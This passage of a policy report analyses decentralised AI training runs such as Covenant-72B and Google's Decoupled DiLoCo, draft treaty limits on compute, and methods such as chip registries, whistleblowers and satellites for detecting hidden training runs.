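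The conditions for approval would be very hard for a permissionless network to meet. Before training began, the country responsible would have to report all the code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training facility, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. Even small changes to the procedure would need prior approval, and the run could use only techniques from an official list.

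Covenant-72B had no single facility to inspect, and the organisers did not know in advance who would take part or what extra data participants would use. Peers could also modify the standard training program. Covenant AI could have trained the same model legally under the draft, but almost certainly not as a permissionless run.

Scher and colleagues would also regulate hardware. Countries would have to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility and allow monitoring there. This goes further than registration, because owners of the smaller clusters covered might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

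Under the draft, one H100 counts as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the limit is 15,840 trillion. Nvidia's specifications list a B200 at about 2,250 trillion on the same basis. The standard Covenant-72B peer had eight B200s, which could perform about 18,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each peer would have exceeded the limit on its own.

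A standard peer would have exceeded the limit only slightly. A server with seven B200s performs 15,750 trillion operations per second, just under the limit. The draft tries to prevent operators from using smaller servers to avoid the limit by also treating chips as one cluster if their owners have connected them "to perform workloads together". Twenty standard peers would then form a single cluster equivalent to about 364 H100s, however far apart they were.

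That clause matters because the network probably wouldn't count as a cluster under another of the draft's tests, which requires the connections between machines to total more than 25 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B's peers had download speeds of up to 500 megabits per second, so 20 of them had a combined total of at most 10 gigabits per second. Low-communication training lets a network run below this limit, which was designed for ordinary clusters.

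These rules partly address the concern that no one is accountable for a peer-to-peer run. Inspectors would not need to find an organiser if they could hold each server's owner responsible, but they would still need to find the servers. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that speed, one unmonitored cluster could match Covenant-72B's training compute in just under a year.

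The draft also restricts research into decentralised training methods that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which projects to supervise and which to ban, and countries would have to stop anyone from publishing, teaching or funding banned work. Research that improved on DiLoCo or SparseLoCo could fall under this article. But both methods are already public, and Scher and colleagues accept that it is hard to restrict a field when many people outside government already have the knowledge.

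Even under a treaty this strict, a visible run would not be easy to stop if its servers were in countries that had not joined. Against those countries, the draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, if they fail, other ways of disrupting the work. Seeing the run would help governments decide when to use these measures.

### The Tornado Cash precedent

Governments have already tried to act against Tornado Cash, a visible online service that nobody fully controlled. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many users' deposits to make cryptocurrency harder to trace. In 2020, its developers gave up the ability to change the central programs, so these would keep working for as long as Ethereum did, even if the developers wanted to stop them.

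In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer use it legally. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended developers' accounts, though it restored the code after the Treasury clarified that people could lawfully publish and discuss it. Other companies blocked access to the service. Use fell sharply, but its programs kept running on the blockchain.

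In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for six users who had challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreign property, but the court held that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025, an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Both men were prosecuted for their part in the service even though they had given up control of its central programs.

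The case suggests that authorities can make a decentralised service much harder to use by acting against the companies and people around it, and that a law written for property and its owners may not apply to software that nobody owns. But the court was interpreting a particular sanctions law, and its reasoning would not prevent a legislature from regulating training runs or the people who take part in them.

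A training run is also much easier to disrupt than Tornado Cash was. Ethereum's participants run Tornado Cash's mixing programs automatically as part of maintaining the blockchain, at little extra cost. Bittensor's blockchain does not train models, so for months Covenant-72B also needed expensive servers, a storage company and an organiser who could fix problems.

Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs have more in common with a model after its release, because the developers cannot remove either from other people's machines.

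## Could a private company or a state use the same methods without publishing?

A private company or a state could technically use the same methods without publishing. Low-communication training requires distant computers to exchange updates, but the updates can stay private. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using a descendant of DiLoCo, and outsiders know about it because the company chose to describe it.

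### What a single owner can leave out

Templar published so much because it had to recruit strangers, judge their work and pay them. A company that uses its own machines doesn't have to do any of this. It assigns the machines to the run, trusts them to follow the program it installed, and pays for chips and electricity through its ordinary accounts. Its sites still need the current weights and one another's updates, but it can send these over its own network.

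A single owner that trusts its machines also saves computing, because it can use nearly all the work they do. Covenant-72B's system discarded some of its peers' updates, and a validator spent time testing others. The owner still has to test the model and look for faulty chips, but it can keep the results private.

A company or state that trains privately can't use strangers' hardware, so it has to buy or rent every chip. This matters little for a run the size of Covenant-72B, which used about 160 chips at a time. A company could put that many in one room, connect them with fast cables, and have no need for low-communication training. The method becomes useful to a single owner that wants more chips than one site can power, or whose chips are already spread across several sites.

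Macrocosmos's Orion-100B run showed that software designed for an open network can work without strangers taking part. The training did not require the company to publish a report, though having a product to promote gave it a reason to.

### Google's version for a single owner

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo for an owner with a very large number of chips, designed mainly to cope with broken hardware. In conventional training, every group of chips has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure can stop them all. In the original DiLoCo, the groups exchange updates less often, but every group still waits for the slowest one at each exchange.

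Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups of chips keep training without waiting for one another. Each group, called a learner, has its own copy of the model, which is divided into 24 fragments. At each step, the learners send one fragment to a central program, the syncer, and keep training while the data is in transit. The syncer combines their versions and sends back the result. Each fragment is synced every 24 steps. The syncer can proceed once one learner has sent its fragment, though it waits briefly for others when there is time. A learner that has stalled misses the update and catches up later.

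Some learners get through more text than others, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both counts restart whenever the learner receives a new version of the fragment. Suppose one learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Counting in millions, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A slower learner that completes only 12 steps of the same size gets 12 × 1 = 12. A learner with half as many chips completes all 24 steps but processes half as much text in each, so it gets 12 × 0.5 = 6.

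The syncer takes these counts from the learners themselves. Google can rely on the counts because it owns every learner. A permissionless network could not safely do the same, because a peer could gain influence by claiming to have processed more text than it had. Gauntlet's tests exist largely because the organisers cannot rely on such claims.

A private run may also have better records than a public one. Google's system logs which learners contributed to each update, how many tokens they had processed, and when machines failed, in enough detail to repeat the run exactly. An inspector could learn far more about the compute used from this log than from Covenant-72B's public record, but would need Google's cooperation or a legal right to see it.

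### What Google tested

The most striking results, on reliability, come from simulations. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system still spent 88% of its computing time on useful work. Conventional training managed 58% if it could drop the broken group and continue with the rest, and 27% if it could not. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard 2026), compares 88% with 27%, which overstates the advantage over the better conventional system. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

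The failures were simulated, but the models were actually trained. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these failures averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, while a conventionally trained model with the same failure rate averaged 69.7%. The two methods also performed about equally at 9 billion parameters, the largest size at which the team compared quality.

Results were more mixed after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against 21.4% for the conventional one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 35.4% against 23.8%. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy for models this small, so the scores don't establish that either method is better.

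Performance also slipped slightly when the team used 16 learners instead of eight. This resembles the weakness Epoch AI found in the original DiLoCo, which gets less efficient as more participants join. The problem is smaller for a single owner, who can divide the hardware into a few large groups, than for an open network, which has to accept participants of any size.

The most relevant experiment for a monitor is Google's 12-billion-parameter run on real machines. Google placed eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can largely get from existing links. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre.

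Douillard also reports that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth in advance. That criticism doesn't affect the finding that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo. But the model was a sixth the size of Covenant-72B, so the larger published demonstration of training over ordinary connections still comes from an open network.

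Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tested whether a run could use spare machines part of the time, as a company might do at night when fewer customers are using them. Increasing the number of learners from four to as many as 16 for parts of the run cut training time by 38%, with no clear loss of quality. In a run like this, the number of chips in use on any one day is a poor guide to the total compute.

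### What large developers have disclosed

Google, OpenAI and other large developers already train across several buildings or sites, and they don't hide these runs but publish few details about them. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, but it had to estimate how many. It assumed that training took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lasted 100 days, and that the chips achieved 30% of their maximum speed. This implies between two and 20 groups of 8,960 chips, which Epoch AI suspects were in two to four buildings, possibly on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

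The resulting estimate of the power supply is 20 to 200 megawatts. OpenAI has disclosed even less about the sites it used for GPT-4.5.

It is becoming ordinary for companies to train models across longer distances. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and that Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes a Google network, Virgo, that links a whole campus into one system, and equipment that Cisco and Marvell are developing to connect distant clusters.

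In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two sites 52 miles apart into one cluster for WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing. The vendor called this the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, but that can be true only in a narrow sense, since OpenAI had already used several data centres for GPT-4.5. If companies can buy this equipment from a supplier, a monitor who finds two linked data centres has no particular reason to suspect the owner of hiding something.

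Epoch AI examined a hypothetical training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It divided the run between 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and connected them with 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre.

The calculation uses conventional data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients after every batch. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion, takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete an update every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed about 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second, for communication. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 190 milliseconds more on a connection of 6 petabits per second.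 Such a connection has 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but building the network would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centres.

Nobody has attempted such a run, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. But the study shows that an owner with enough money can spread a frontier run over thousands of kilometres without using DiLoCo or any other method from the open networks.

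A training run spread across the 23 sites would still be conspicuous, because even the smallest site would have about 300 megawatts, and few data centres were that large in 2023. Epoch AI notes that dividing the run between a thousand or more sites would bring little benefit, except perhaps for concealment. Developers are therefore unlikely to choose very small sites for commercial reasons alone.

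### Claims about state-run training

The public evidence about states is much weaker. 0G Labs says it developed the technology behind its 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile, a state-controlled Chinese telephone company. 0G Labs claims the method, DiLoCoX, communicates 357 times more efficiently than conventional training and works over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections.

The press release behind these claims calls the research peer-reviewed but says it appeared on a preprint server, where authors can post papers without peer review. The research is evidence that a state-owned company was interested in low-communication training. It doesn't show that the Chinese government ordered, paid for or ran any training.

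In 2024, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on social media that China had trained a single AI model across several data centres. He had heard this in a private conversation and did not name the developer or the model. The claim could easily be true, since American companies were doing the same thing, but outsiders have no way to check it.

The table grades the main claims about training across several sites.

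| Claim | Where it comes from | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions | Google's technical paper | **Strong.** It gives the method and measurements, though it is the company's own account. |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres | OpenAI | **Fairly strong.** The developer said so, but gave few details. |
| Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings | Epoch AI's estimate | **Moderate** for the use of several buildings, **weak** for their number and location. |
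| WhiteFiber operates two distant sites as one cluster | DriveNets, its supplier | **Moderate.** The claim is specific but promotional, and concerns a cluster, not a finished model. |
| China Mobile helped to develop DiLoCoX | 0G Labs | **Moderate** for the company's involvement, **very weak** as evidence of a state programme. |
| China trained one model across several data centres | An analyst's second-hand report | **Weak.** It names no developer, model or site. |

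A state with its own data centres and telephone network would need little else to use these methods without publishing its work, because the main methods are public and its engineers could read the papers. This ability is not evidence that any government has done so.

### Undisclosed and hidden runs

With an undisclosed run, a developer can refuse to tell the public where it trained a model but still give a regulator the full details. Even if the developer has told nobody, the regulator knows whom to ask. With a hidden run, the regulator first has to discover that the run exists.

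While a training run is under way, outsiders can't always tell whether it is being hidden or is an ordinary commercial run. Companies often announce a model only when it is ready, so the public may not know about either kind of run for months.

None of the cases in the table documents a hidden run. In most of them, the developer or a business partner announced the work, and Moorhead's report is too vague to classify. This is weak evidence about how common hidden runs are, because a successful one would not appear in a list of public examples.

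In the 2026 modelling paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that large training runs below proposed reporting thresholds would be feasible, at extra cost. The model can't show that anyone has tried this, and the extra cost is a reason not to unless a company or state would gain something from it.

Most companies currently have little to gain from hiding their training, because it would cost more and current rules impose very few requirements on a model the size of Covenant-72B. Stricter rules would give them more reason to hide, so the lack of a motive today is a poor guide to how developers would behave under a treaty. A government that wanted a model for military or intelligence work might have reasons for secrecy regardless of the rules on training.

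### Consortia and developers that change mode

Whitelisted consortia fall between open networks and private runs. One example is Project Tapestry of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. A consortium's organiser can recruit by invitation, share the weights only with members, and settle the costs by contract, so it has no technical need for a public ledger or dashboard.

A consortium would find it harder than a single company to keep a run hidden, because staff at every member would know about it and some members may want to announce their part. Prime Intellect publicised INTELLECT-1 even though only approved participants could join, but another organiser could use the same software without announcing the run.

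Developers can also change their methods from one model to the next. Prime Intellect moved to a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, which Epoch AI describes as a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company didn't hide the change, and the public knows about the model, but a monitor who followed only the company's network of contributors would have missed the training.

The change need not be permanent. Epoch AI thinks that the success of INTELLECT-3 could lead to larger decentralised runs of the same type.

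0G Labs, by contrast, has become more open. In March 2026, it announced that it had begun retraining its 107-billion-parameter model in public, and promised to release the weights, the checkpoints and information about the data. If it keeps that promise, outsiders will be able to test its claims about the model far more thoroughly than they could from a press release. A monitor therefore has to classify each run separately, because a developer's previous project may be a poor guide to how open the next one will be.

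### Do open networks help private imitators?

Open networks publish working code and detailed accounts of what went wrong, which presumably helps imitators somewhat. But they did not invent the basic method of training separately and periodically combining the results, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues trace back to at least 1993. The use of two optimisers, one for each participant's local training and one for the shared model, came from research on federated learning, in which many devices train one model while each keeps its own data. Google DeepMind then adapted this approach to language models.

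Large companies have their own reasons to improve these methods and would keep doing so if every permissionless network closed. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind and Meta have both produced significant research on decentralised training, partly because it helps them reuse older chips and cope with failures.

The open projects' clearest contribution has been to compression. When Google's team reduced each number in an update from 16 bits to four, the model's loss rose by only 0.09%, but at two bits it rose by 32%, which the team considered unacceptable. Covenant-72B's peers used two bits and left out most of the numbers, and the resulting model still worked. They compressed their updates much further than Google did in its published tests, though the comparison isn't exact. The models and training methods differed, and SparseLoCo, the method used for Covenant-72B, carries unsent changes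 forward to later updates.

Permissionless projects and other AI developers now draw on each other's work. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite Covenant-72B as one of several variants of DiLoCo. They point to MuLoCo for better compression, and two of its researchers also worked on Covenant-72B. Templar used DeMo, a method developed by Nous Research, in its first run with Gauntlet. A private developer can read all of this work without contributing anything.

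Published methods help some organizations more than others. Google has its own researchers and would lose little if the open projects stopped publishing. A smaller company, or a government team without much experience, would gain more from a program that already works and from reports of the problems others had with it. Evidence that a 72-billion-parameter model can be trained over ordinary internet connections would also remove some of the risk of trying.

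A developer with no strangers to check or pay has no use for much of what distinguishes the permissionless networks, such as Gauntlet's scoring. The published design that best suits a single owner is Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, and its paper gives step-by-step procedures for both the learners and the syncer.

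## Should detection effort go to hidden runs instead?

The argument for concentrating on hidden runs has four premises:

1. Anyone who looks for an open run can find it.
2. Open runs are far smaller than frontier runs.
3. Other developers can use the same methods without anyone noticing.
4. Monitors have limited staff, money and time.

The argument does not quite show that monitors should spend their effort on hidden runs. Such runs may be harder to find and could be larger, but searching for them is worthwhile only if they are reasonably likely to exist and a bigger search would find more of them. The argument works better as a claim about where to put the next member of staff. One analyst can read most of what the open networks publish, so a second would add little there but might add a lot by tracing unexplained chip purchases. Read this way, the argument does not require anyone to stop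 watching the open networks.

### How well the premises hold up

Open runs are easy to find because their organisers have to recruit. Soon after INTELLECT-2 started, Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 409* that it had 18 contributors, from America, Australia and Northern Europe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring public research might be effective against people who break rules without hiding it. Some training can stay hidden even after a run is found. Teutonic's miners train in private, and anyone can continue training a released model on their own machines.

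The size premise is also true for now, since Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger. The policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that models with 8 billion parameters could match GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its launch. If training keeps getting more efficient, an open network could produce a dangerous model while still far behind the frontier.

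The third premise describes a possibility. Google's run across four regions and Rahman's modelling support it, but no hidden run has been documented. The focus on methods is also slightly misleading. The hardware for a run the size of Covenant-72B fits in one room, so a secretive operator would not need low-communication training for it. A frontier run needs a vast number of chips whatever the method. In either case, a monitor has to find chips that nobody has accounted for.

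*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has catalogued house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

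Just one per cent of the remaining 3.36 million chips, about 34,000, could support a substantial run. If each performed like an H100 and achieved 30% of its maximum speed, they could do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 180 times the total for Covenant-72B. This does not mean that anyone is doing so, and most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses whose purchases researchers have not traced.

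Every monitor has limited resources, but watching public networks hardly competes with searching for hidden runs. An academic can read a blockchain, while only a government can order a company to open its data centre or ask an intelligence agency for help. Checking the data centres that developers declare competes more seriously with looking for those they don't. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on facilities already under control. Two of the eight included no method for finding hidden capacity.

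*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, explains why such a gap matters. A monitor has to establish that developers' declared computing follows the rules and that they have no large amount of undeclared computing. A developer who wants to break the rules will choose whichever route carries the lower risk of being caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% of those elsewhere. Their chance of catching a careful violator is then about 20%, and raising the first figure to 99% would not change it. This is a good reason to put more effort into finding hidden computing, but that effort should come out of the budget for declared data centres, since monitoring the open networks takes so little.

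### Three objections

A visible run can still do harm when its organiser releases the model. Nobody can withdraw Covenant-72B's released weights, and thousands of people could misuse a dangerous successor. An operator who hides a run will probably keep the model private, so fewer people could misuse it.

How serious this is depends on what people can already download. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it. Companies also release open weights, and a model weaker than theirs gives an attacker little that is new. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model from 2023, so its marginal risk is probably small. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training would matter more if those companies stopped releasing weights. A monitor therefore has good reason to test each new model from the open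 networks, which is much easier than searching for hidden runs.

Rapid growth might also close the size gap, though runs in 2026 have fallen behind the earlier trend. Clark predicted in Import AI that a decentralised run of 70 to 100 billion parameters would appear by December 2025. Covenant-72B was in training by then and finished within a few months, so he was about right on parameter count, which is easier to increase than compute.

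A monitor need not predict this growth, because open networks announce their runs. It can decide now what would justify more attention, such as a run above 10²⁵ FLOP or a model that does well on a test of dangerous abilities, and wait until that happens. Hidden runs give no such warning, so preparation is more useful there.

Ball thinks policymakers who try to control AI may repeat the War on Drugs, "driving much of AI development into the dark". Harsh penalties would probably close some permissionless networks and push others to accept only approved contributors or use rented machines, making them less visible to outsiders. Ball offers an analogy rather than evidence from AI, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

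His objection is to penalties, so it doesn't apply to reading a public dashboard, but it does affect how a monitor should use what it reads. If organisers found that any detail they published could lead to a fine, they would have a reason to adopt the designs that let strangers contribute while disclosing less. A regulator that wants to keep this source of information should avoid punishing people for providing it.

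### The runs that nobody counts

Lists of known training runs include only runs that their operators published something about or that somebody noticed. Epoch AI based its survey of decentralised training on more than 100 papers, and papers do not usually cover secret runs. Using such a list to estimate how common hidden runs are would always give an answer close to zero, even if there were many.

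Some invented numbers show how little this absence proves. Suppose three hidden runs take place and each has a 20% chance of discovery. Each has an 80% chance of escaping notice, so the chance that all three escape is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

A monitor would find none of them about half the time.

The same numbers show how far a monitor should change its mind after finding nothing. Suppose it began by thinking that there were either three hidden runs or none, with a 50% chance of each. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that there are three is

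(0.5 × 0.51) ÷ (0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

The search has reduced the monitor's estimate only from 50% to 34%. If each run had an 80% chance of discovery, all three would go undetected less than 1% of the time, and the estimate would fall below 1%. Better detection is useful even if it never finds anything, because a state that keeps to an agreement wants good evidence that the others do too.

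This calculation assumes that discovering one run does not affect the chance of discovering another. If all three were in a country where the monitor had no sources, it would tend to miss them all, and finding none would be even weaker evidence that they don't exist. The starting estimate of 50% is also invented. Bias in the list of known runs is a reason to be uncertain about hidden ones, but it is not evidence that there are many.

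Nuclear weapons offer a partial comparison. Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), acknowledges that the public would not know about a successfully hidden weapons programme, but gives reasons to think there have not been many. States build nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and they get neither unless others know about the weapons.

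A company that wants to sell access to a model has a similar reason to announce it, but a government that wants one for intelligence work or a company that wants one for its own research does not. Training also produces nothing like the shock wave of a nuclear test, and nobody has an AI equivalent of the sensor network that detected all six tests North Korea is known to have carried out.

### Who holds which view

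Most writing on decentralised training is about whether governments could still regulate AI through its hardware if developers no longer trained models in one place. This work is relevant to hidden runs, but little of it directly compares them with open ones.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments have few buyers to track. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to detect a customer who split a run between them. Large data centres also require construction that is hard to hide.

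The case in the 2025 article also relied on the large fibre-optic projects that would be needed to connect distant sites. That part has since weakened, because Google's four-region run managed largely with existing links. However, Google's model was far below the frontier, and the points about chips and ownership do not depend on cables. Transformer added that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips and might remove some of the features that make training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told the outlet that this was highly uncertain.

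Heim also co-wrote Baker's 2025 paper, which includes large, dispersed collections of chips among the things a monitor must look for. This is compatible with Heim's comments to Transformer, since both rely on tracking the chips.

Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They expect decentralised projects to multiply, possibly as fast as blockchain networks did, "with no clear way of overseeing or regulating them". But they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and good defences exist. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need.

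Epoch AI argues more narrowly that open networks limit which models regulation can reach, if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres. Judging by Covenant-72B, this limit is currently at least 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A rule for models smaller than that would have to account for the networks, but a rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP would not need to yet. Epoch AI does not expect the limit to reach the largest models this decade.

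Ball's criticism of thresholds, published after California's governor vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, goes further. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more small companies. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable. He expected decentralised training to make matters worse, because the state would find it harder to see a developer's computing. He wants governments to assume that they do not control AI and to build institutions that can cope with it.

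Lawmakers have not followed this advice so far. The California law that took effect in 2026 uses the same compute threshold that SB 1047 originally did. Ball's argument is strongest against a threshold that lawmakers never revise, and weaker against using a threshold to decide which companies to ask for information.

Developers still need specialised chips from a few suppliers to train frontier models, so a monitor can ignore nearly all of the world's computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the most sceptical position, from Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and considers it unrealistic to govern because doing so would require total control of the infrastructure. That argument would be convincing if frontier models could be trained on any computer.

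Clark is more interested in who gets to build AI than in who can detect it. He wrote in 2025 that decentralised training "will alter the political economy of superintelligence". According to BTC-ECHO, he later called it a "political technology", a way for people outside the big technology companies to take part in the AI race. Jacob's Research Journal (2026), a personal blog, counted decentralised training in 15 of 50 issues of his newsletter up to April 2026. Yet his 2026 assessment of Covenant-72B was modest. If Clark is right about the politics, governments have a reason to follow the open networks regardless of how hard they are to find.

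### What could reveal a run that publishes nothing

The proposals for finding hidden computing deal mainly with large operations. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, so a hidden run of that size would be outside their scope. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need. A government can use some on its own, others require the suspected country to admit inspectors, and the rest depend on rules about how companies make chips.

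**Chip registries.** A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a company has registered 50,000 chips but 500 of them, or 1%, are not where it says. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a sample of 300 chips, the chance of detection rises to 95%. Inspectors can therefore catch a fairly small diversion without inspecting every chip. Sampling would work even if the missing chips were spread across many small clusters, because inspectors only check whether chips are missing from the declared site.

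A registry could cover both companies and states, because few firms can make the hardware. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if monitors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement began. The main difficulty is the millions of chips already in use. Seven of the eight proposals they reviewed in July 2026 included some kind of registry, but a comprehensive one would still have to be built and agreed on.

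Purchase and financial records are available sooner. Governments already collect customs data, which could show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need. Banks already report suspicious payments, and governments could ask them to flag large purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They also point to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks who is receiving American defence exports before and after they are shipped.

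These records are most useful against companies, which need banks, suppliers and often cloud providers that must obey the law. They are less useful against a government that buys from its own suppliers, although its imports can still appear in another country's records. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify large customers would help, but Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on these rules was moving too slowly.

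**Whistleblowers and interviews.** A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a team of nine, the number of authors on the Covenant-72B paper, it would be about 9%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows why this method suits frontier runs much better than small ones. Automating AI research could make the method less useful by reducing the number of people involved.

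Governments have run similar programmes in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. After Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million. Baker and colleagues think such programmes for AI would take little preparation to set up, but are unsure how well they would work.

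Insider reports should work better against companies than against states. A company's employees can go to their government, while an employee of a secret state project would have to contact a foreign or international body. Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which would require the state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they think states would sign a strict treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread, and some insiders would then share that fear. They also suggest interviewing hardware vendors and cooling technicians, who may know about a data centre without knowing its purpose.

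Regulators can inspect domestic companies if the law allows it, but inspecting a state requires its consent, usually through a treaty. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year, and the chemical weapons treaty allows inspections at short notice when one country suspects another of violating it. No comparable system exists for AI. Inspectors can learn a great deal about a site they enter, but they need other information to decide which sites to visit.

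**Satellites and energy use.** According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide are larger than this, so a government could examine all of them. Electricity records can also roughly indicate how much computing a site does. Governments can already use these methods against both companies and states, but Covenant-72B's 160 chips would have been much too few to attract attention.

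**National intelligence.** Spies and intercepted communications are the main option against a state that refuses to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible within a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has similarly often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence, and may suspect the government that supplies it of ulterior motives.

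But AI research is harder to detect than most weapons programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Intelligence agencies might therefore start by looking for the people and organisations most likely to do the work, as they have in searches for secret weapons projects.

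Chips could eventually report violations themselves. Wasil and colleagues point out that Nvidia has sold graphics cards that could detect Ethereum mining. Recognising forbidden AI training would be much harder, and Baker and colleagues describe severe, unsolved security problems. Such a system would also not cover chips already sold, unless their owners replaced or modified them.

| Measure | Against companies | Against states | Available today? |
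|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with random checks | Strong | Strong if chipmaking countries take part | No; proposed |
| Purchase, customs and bank records | Strong | Moderate, mainly for imports | Partly; general systems exist |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Strong for large teams | Uncertain | Partly; proven in other fields |
| Inspections | Strong, with a law | Strong, with a treaty | Not as a system for AI |
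| Satellite images and energy data | Good for large sites | Good for large sites | Yes |
| National intelligence | Useful, within legal limits | Often the main option | Yes |
| Chips that report violations | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | No; needs research |

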